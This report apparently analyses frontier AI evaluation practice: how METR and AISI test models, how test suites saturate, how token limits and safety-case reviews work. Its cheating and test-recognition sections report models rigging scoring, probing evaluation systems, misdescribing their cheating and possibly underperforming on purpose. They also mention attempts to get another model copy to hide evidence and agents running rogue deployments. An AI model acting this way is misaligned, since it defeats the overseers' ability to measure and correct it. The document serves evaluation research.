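To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes almost everything, the falling part of the curve lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on a handful of results. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was less than five times the bottom, compared with more than 12 times for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later.

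The change surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts had been much too conservative.

In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on some of the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended task, as well as on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. This is a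 weaker basis for ruling out a danger than a low score on hard tasks, because a better scaffold might prevent the mistakes.

A suite that the best closed models have just saturated should still work on open-weight models for some months. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

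Tests in other fields may last longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Saturation also matters less if the hardest tasks are as hard as the threshold, because a model that passes them all has crossed it. It is a problem when a suite runs out of hard tasks before a model reaches the threshold, as OpenAI's biology tests did with o3.

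### Cheating and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's next problem was cheating, which harder tasks alone would not have solved. On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

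METR had to decide what to do with the runs in which the model cheated. The same data gave three very different time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule changed the result as much as about 18 months of model development would.

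METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

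METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which is the most important thing for a safety test to catch. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

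AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was not unusual in trying to cheat. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, without breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task. AISI used another AI model to search the records for violations and found attempts by every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the highest. The true rates may be higher, because the model searching the records can miss cases.

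Some models searched the web for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the scoring software to see if it would leak the answer. In one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect. But more capable models may become better at hiding their cheating. Asking models about it is already unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning is not much more reliable, since many cheated without mentioning it there. A few considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

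AISI therefore has staff read the records before it publishes a result. To the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any of its published scores. Reading the records takes time that evaluators with a week or two of access can hardly spare. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs, and at that rate a round of 1,000 runs would contain about 126 attempts to find and check.

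Testers can close the loopholes and write clearer rules, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. But every fix changes the test slightly, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating raises a model's score, but recognising a test can lower it. Tests often have telltale features, such as an invented company, unusually tidy instructions or a flag to find. A model that notices them could underperform on purpose, or avoid harmful actions it would take elsewhere.

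Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but these signs are becoming less informative. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often models say they are in a test. Further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less, partly because the fact that they are in a test will be too obvious to need stating. He agrees with Anthropic that test recognition was not yet distorting the results much.

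METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment it was working in. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught incidents during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and had told METR about them. This suggested that the company would also notice something worse.

If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR does not think an ordinary pre-release test can settle whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean result may therefore become less reassuring over time even if nobody changes the test. Test recognition is the hardest of the four problems to plan for because it is unclear how fast this happens.

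### Compute limits that are too low

Evaluators have to limit how long a model can work on a task, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

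According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for severe harm. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated network. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

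The best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours on AISI's hacking tasks when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. The higher limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

Raising the token limit slightly is a poor way to check whether it is too low. AISI found that each doubling of the limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

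AISI now tests models at several token limits and plots the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that even when the line is flat, the test itself may have prevented the model from using more tokens. For example, AISI had to add a tool that compressed the record of a model's earlier work before models could use the larger allowance. But more tokens do not help on every test. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit.

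Irregular suggests choosing the limit at which the average cost of a success is lowest. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is less suitable for ruling out a danger, because a determined attacker may keep paying beyond that point.

So far, higher token limits have been affordable. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some newer tests use far more tokens, and one recent model used up to a billion to rebuild existing software from scratch. At the per-token rate of AISI's most expensive attempts, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Testing a single model with six attempts at each of 60 such tasks would then cost about $430,000, which is most of a one-area team's annual computing budget in IFP's cost model.

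### How hard do new tasks need to be?

Models keep improving while a team builds its suite, so tasks that look hard at the start may be easy by the time the suite is ready. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that building takes B months, the suite then has to last L months, and the task length that models can handle doubles every d months. The headroom the suite needs is:

hardest tasks ÷ today's limit = 2^((B + L) ÷ d)

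If the suite takes nine months to build and has to last a year, and the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, that length will double 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25 times. The hardest tasks in the suite must therefore be 2^5.25, or about 38, times as long as the longest that models can handle when work begins.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's older estimate was seven months. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the same rate for METR's November update. He also cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

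For hacking, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the 2.5-million-token limit. A trend 60% steeper would have a doubling time of roughly 2.9 months, although the two figures cover slightly different periods. The table applies each doubling time to the same 21 months.

| Field and estimate | Doubling time (months) | Headroom | Today's limit | Hardest tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
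| Software, METR's older estimate | 7 | 8 times | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Software, example above | 4 | 38 times | 40 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Software, latest estimate | 3.6 | 57 times | 40 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Hacking, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 | 22 times | 2 hours | 44 hours |
| Hacking, 50 million tokens | 2.9 | 150 times | 14 hours | 2,100 hours |

The hacking figures use the 80% time horizon, so they are not directly comparable with the software figures. But they show how badly a low token limit can mislead planners. A team that tested with 2.5 million tokens would build tasks up to 44 hours long, when it needed some nearly 50 times as long.

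Small errors in the doubling time also matter. If the 3.6-month figure were off by up to 10%, the range of variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the headroom could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 times instead of 57.

METR's own suite offers a rough check on the formula. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours, and METR trusts the suite up to 16 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models should reach that limit six months later, in late May 2026. METR posted its warning on 8 May. The close match is weak evidence for the formula, because it is only one case and some of the same models were used to estimate the doubling time.

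A 1,500-hour task takes more than nine months of full-time work. Timing six people on each of 20 such tasks would keep the 20 part-time contractors in the earlier example busy for nearly nine years. A team can't realistically build a suite like this with measured human baselines.

A team can instead plan for the suite to have a shorter life. If AI helps the team build the suite in four and a half months, and the team replaces the hardest tasks every six months, the necessary headroom falls to about 7.5 times the starting limit. If that limit is 40 hours, the longest tasks would take about 300 hours. These would still be difficult to build, but experts could estimate their length and a few people might attempt them.

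The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which may be too optimistic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The 3.6-month figure may already reflect some of this speedup. But if the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the headroom for a 21-month plan would rise from 57 times to more than 3,000 times.

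### What happens when testing falls behind

A team that builds too few hard tasks may learn of a danger late or not at all. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out how this could happen with a simple model. They treat danger as a single number that rises as AI improves. At each level of danger, the tests have some rate of detection, which depends on how much effort went into them. If that rate is a constant k, and AI has gone a distance D beyond the threshold, then:

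chance that testers have missed the crossing = e^(−k × D)

Bova and colleagues give an example in which danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one point in each period. They compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the detection rate. They then lower the rate to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

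| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Testing continues at every level: chance of missing the crossing | Close to 0 | Just under 10% |
| Average delay if testers detect it | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Testing nearly stops above level 6: chance of missing the crossing | About 10% | About 40% |
| Average delay if testers detect it | Just under 0.5 periods | 1.27 periods |

A rate of 0.5 for the weak tests reproduces these results. With testing at every level, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. When testing nearly stops, it is e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. The delay in the last row is shorter because it leaves out the cases in which testers never notice the crossing, so it isn't an improvement.

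If the threshold lies above the point where testing tails off, the chance of missing it rises past 80%, even for a team whose easier tests are excellent. An evaluator with a saturated suite is in roughly this position. If one period represents a four-month doubling in task length, strong tests would detect the crossing after about two months and weak ones after six.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, not as forecasts. Their model also has no false alarms, so it cannot represent cheating. It is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. A team that tests only near today's limit may miss a later threshold, while one that tests only far above it gets no warning as models approach that level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the work between the two, which a newcomer could do by building a few very hard tasks before it needs them.

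### Can open-ended challenges or real use replace fixed suites?

After its trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried a different approach on Claude Opus 5.5. In an evaluation published on 22 September, METR (2026) used only five tasks over 10 business days of access. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of arguments that already had ratings.

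METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to check whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It said external testing was consistent with this.

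METR (2026) relied on similar evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the model's speedrun performance, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Open-ended challenges can still separate models that would all score near the top of an ordinary test suite. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a related contest. Each model's score is the share of the gap to the human record that it closed. Fable 5 closed about 82%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. The score has no fixed maximum, since a model could beat the record. Testers can also use the existing record instead of timing a new group of people.

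But one contest covers a narrow set of skills, and a model may have learned some of the winning methods from public records. An evaluator with a week of access also could not repeat Fable 5's best result, which took almost nine days of running time. The bigger difficulty for Level 3 is that nobody has shown what share of the gap would be dangerous. Evaluators can use a challenge like this to rank models, but they can't use it to rule anything out until they link it to a threat model.

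Tasks that need human judgment have similar strengths and weaknesses. They can test work such as choosing a research direction, to which progress on program-scored tasks may not carry over, but human scores are slower to collect and easier to dispute. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims about AI's abilities, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

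Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. It has no top score, and ordinary work gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. METR now recommends that developers work with it to study incidents inside the company, whether the company's own agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up research. Its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on far more internal information than its tests of Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 had.

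Even so, its estimate that progress had doubled in speed was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The public version was also heavily redacted, so outsiders could not check much of the reasoning. A new evaluator would first have to persuade a developer to grant this kind of access.

Evidence from real use is a worse substitute for tests when the danger is misuse, because by the time it shows that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the harm may already have happened. A developer can learn something from blocked requests or from a limited release to trusted users, but neither shows what a determined attacker could achieve. Teams that test for biological and cyber risks will therefore have to keep replacing their fixed tasks, and should budget for this from the start.

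## How long does it take to turn test results into a trustworthy safety case?

Even an up-to-date test suite produces only scores. A developer still has to explain in writing why those scores show that a model is safe enough to use, and outsiders have to check the explanation. Anthropic published its first reviewed argument of this kind five months after launching the main model it covered. The outside reviewer, METR, spent ten weeks on that review and between four and twelve weeks on later ones. Anthropic was already using the models when these reviews came out, so METR was checking decisions the company had already made.

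### How an inability argument works

The simplest kind of safety case argues that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and AISI, call this an inability argument. Their November 2024 template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and supports it in six steps:

1. **Scope.** The developer separates known kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds it promises to watch for them after release, update the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary.
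2. **Risk models.** For known attacks, it picks the easiest routes to harm, such as helping a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. A model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. **Tasks.** It replaces the real attack with tasks it can test safely, such as finding and exploiting flaws in practice systems.
4. **Pass mark.** It measures how a non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice do on those tasks with only internet search.
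5. **Result.** It shows that the model does not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.
6. **Elicitation.** It shows that the testers got about as much out of the model as a real attacker could.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. The table gives the main ones and who could supply the missing evidence.

| Step | What could defeat it | Who can supply the evidence |
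|---|---|---|
| Scope | A new attack does harm before anyone notices, or the company is unwilling to withdraw a profitable model | The developer and government, after release |
| Risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Tasks | Testers choose tasks the model is bad at, or miss how separate skills combine | The evaluation team, with outside experts |
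| Pass mark | Volunteers are less determined than real attackers | The evaluation team, through baselines |
| Result | Testers make mistakes in running or scoring the tests | The evaluation team, with an independent check |
| Elicitation | Attackers have better training data or private techniques, or the model fails on purpose | The evaluation team, if the developer lets it train the model further |

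An evaluation team can therefore support the middle of the argument well, but the top less well. It cannot show that a company would withdraw a dangerous model, and without government help it may not know about secret attack methods. It also cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that judgment to others because it also depends on the model's benefits.

Some claims in the template have no evidence behind them. For example, it assumes that testers can underestimate a model only if they don't try hard enough or the model is sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues think the hardest problem for safety cases may be knowing whether the list of dangers is complete.

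They also suggest giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of being sound, and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has about a 53% chance of being sound (0.9⁶). To reach 95% overall, each step would need to be about 99% certain. If the argument fails, the model might still be safe, but the developer would not have shown it.

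An inability argument no longer works once a model passes the capability tests, as Astra did. The developer then has to argue either that its safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would reliably choose not to cause any. Capability tests cannot establish either claim. The developer needs tests of its safeguards to support the first, and evidence about how it trained the model to support the second.

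### From AISI's plan to a worked example

AISI took nine months to get from a plan to a worked example. In August 2024, it announced that it would sketch safety cases for more advanced models than existed at the time, focusing on loss of control. It published the hacking template 12 weeks later. The template dealt instead with misuse by people, which Goemans and colleagues chose because researchers understood that threat better than loss of control.

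In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* also sketched an inability argument based on "red lines", or abilities that a model must not have. It warned that such a case might not be sound even for the next generation of models.

In February 2025, AISI released papers on how safety cases could help companies put their safety policies into practice. On 29 May, it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution a week earlier, so companies already needed this kind of argument.

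These dates show how long it took to develop a method, not how long it takes to apply one. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no finished safety case for a real model.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers in older industries start a safety case when they begin developing a system and update it until the system is retired. An AI developer that followed this practice would start writing its safety case before it had a model to test, and would revise the case with each new model.

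### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest thing in practice to a reviewed safety case. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument from eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an account of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

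METR has reviewed several of these reports. The table shows the time from the start of METR's work, or from the date of the first draft it received, to the publication of its review.

| Subject | Dates | Weeks | Non-public evidence | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August–28 October 2025 | 10 | Full report, internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | Whether a model could hide bad goals without writing them down |
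| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February–12 March 2026 | 4 | Full report, answers to more than 24 questions | Whether the model had recognised the alignment tests |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March–8 May 2026 | 9 | Background document, survey questions | Whether a staff survey supported the conclusion |
| Automated research by Anthropic's July 2026 models | 12 August–5 November 2026 | 12 | Full report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold |

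METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, but it often disagreed about the reasons.

The report on Opus 4 was a pilot that dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model might take on its own that could lead to a catastrophe later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities and that METR knew every important way to improve the model's performance.

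The checklist exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it managed only one such interview before publication. Even with unusually good access, METR had to rely on some important facts it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

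An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues. The final version listed 12, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original 23. Much of the ten weeks evidently went into improving the argument as well as judging it.

METR (2026) raised a similar concern about hidden intentions in its shorter review of Opus 4.6. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected that there might be more. It recommended looking more closely at whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

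### A survey that could not rule anything out

METR's most critical review dealt with whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

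The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 had chosen that answer, because an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was close to zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. But it objected that people may be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey.

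METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the company based on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The review of Opus 4.6's sabotage risk also cited several uneventful weeks of public use as a reason for some confidence.

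A developer can't use that kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model. If METR had done these reviews before release, it would have needed better tests or more information from Anthropic. A pre-release review may therefore need more time than the four and nine weeks these took.

### METR's reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway.

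*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report. That allows a reviewer to find gaps in an argument but not to check its facts.

METR went much further on automated research, and questioned how Anthropic had described AI's effect on the speed of its work. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

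METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The threshold in Anthropic's policy was a doubling, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Readers of the public report could easily have thought that the company was comfortably below the threshold when it was too close to tell.

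The review was part of a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks for one danger at one company. The staff studied data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use as well as benchmark scores.

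The inside data did not settle the matter, which shows that a reviewer with excellent access can still be left with a judgment call. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic understated its earlier models' scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

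Readers had even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

### The Frontier Risk Report

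Reviewing one company's report at a time leaves out companies that do not write reports. In its update for September to November 2025, METR announced that it would start assessing the risk of losing control of AI across the industry. It was seeking about $5 million for this work in 2026.

In a pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR did the assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published it on 19 May.

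| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Announcement to start of assessment | About 3 months |
| Assessment | 4 weeks |
| End of assessment to publication | 9 weeks |
| **Total** | **About 6 months** |

Publishing the results took more than twice as long as the four-week assessment. METR wrote a private report for each company, got permission to use confidential information and then wrote the public version. The assessment used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which would have been very hard to build within the same period, so a newcomer would need them ready in advance.

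METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept a large one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding was already becoming outdated when the report was published.

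METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a particular model before its release. This kind of assessment doesn't have to fit into the days before a launch, and it also covers models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR lists several ways in which the process still favoured them:

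- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any point before it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.
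- It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The option to leave quietly is the most worrying of the four because, if only companies that expect a tolerable result stay, the public will get too favorable a picture of the industry without knowing it. All four companies stayed this time, but a fifth could have dropped out without readers learning of it.

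METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and it lists a second round from August to October. It worked at Anthropic during those months, so it seems to have studied one company in depth instead of covering four again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team almost the same access as its own employees. The team's six members get company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

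Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR.

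OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works on an agreed set of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The terms on which METR publishes have varied a great deal from one project to the next:

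| Publication | Date | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4 pilot report | October 2025 | Review the text before publication |
| Review on automated research | May 2026 | Redact or veto |
| Frontier Risk Report | May 2026 | Withhold its own information or leave quietly |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Edit the text, subject to METR's final approval |
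| Review on misalignment | October 2026 | Redact or veto |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress | November 2026 | Redact non-public information |

Anthropic did not use its vetoes, and METR reports that the company's comments did not change METR's conclusions in the October 2025 or October 2026 reviews. The editing right was the most troubling of these terms because readers can't tell which words came from the company. METR (2026) disclosed that arrangement at the top of the summary.

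By November 2026, METR had stronger rights to publish but could show readers less of what it had found. This is probably because an evaluator that looks deeper into a company bases more of its conclusions on commercial secrets.

### Is an embedded evaluator still independent?

The reviews are the best argument for deep access. Without that access, METR would probably not have learned about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, the employee who never answered the survey question, or the private estimate close to two. Each affected how much trust Anthropic's argument deserved, and none was apparent from the company's public claims.

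Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. An embedded team's work is especially hard to repeat, because nobody else can see the same data.

The main worry is that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will judge it too leniently. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part. It takes no payment for this work and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The operational part is harder for any embedded team to meet, because the team uses the company's equipment and can work only as long as the company gives it access.

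METR has published findings unwelcome to Anthropic. In May, while Anthropic still had a veto, METR called the company's evidence inadequate. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly passed a warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR is not merely lending Anthropic its name, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release, or how a less established evaluator would behave under the same pressure.

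*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to ask evaluators to verify safety cases on loss of control. Cotra writes that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions the way scientists would and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

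Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of her ideal because of the redactions. Her argument is strongest for loss of control. For hacking, a template like the one by Goemans and colleagues produces claims specific enough to check. METR's reviews found real errors even in arguments it could not fully verify, so there is no need to wait for a mature science before starting.

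Deep access seems necessary for Level 4, since an outsider who sees only the published report cannot know what the company left out. Such access threatens the evaluator's independence, but better terms can reduce that threat. An evaluator should be able to publish its disagreement without permission, say where the company has redacted something important, and disclose if the company ends the work early. A second evaluator with the same access would also help, because outsiders could see whether the two agreed.

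Six people would take up nearly a quarter of METR's 25 technical staff, and a one-area team of 11 could hardly spare that many for a single company.

### Time to allow for a first case

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and gave METR a draft of the sabotage report on 20 August, three months later. The review and revisions took another ten weeks. Some of the writing may have begun before the launch, and Anthropic had an internal review team, so a newcomer that already has test results would probably need about six months.

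Later cases should go faster, because the developer can reuse the structure of the argument. But a new danger, or a model that has saturated the old tests, can require a new argument. The review of automated research took more than twice as long as that spring's review of sabotage, though both covered Opus 4.6.

This work would be hard to fit in before a release. The 20 business days in the European code would cover only the shortest of METR's reviews and leave no time for testing. A developer that wants a reviewed safety case at launch will have to write most of it while the model is still in training, let the reviewers start on an early checkpoint, and use the last few weeks to check what has changed.

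Reviewers also need preparation. METR began reviewing the Opus 4 report 29 months after publishing its first model tests. Much of that delay was because companies used to offer little access, so a new evaluator might be ready sooner. But it would still need enough experience of failed tests to know which of a company's assumptions to question.
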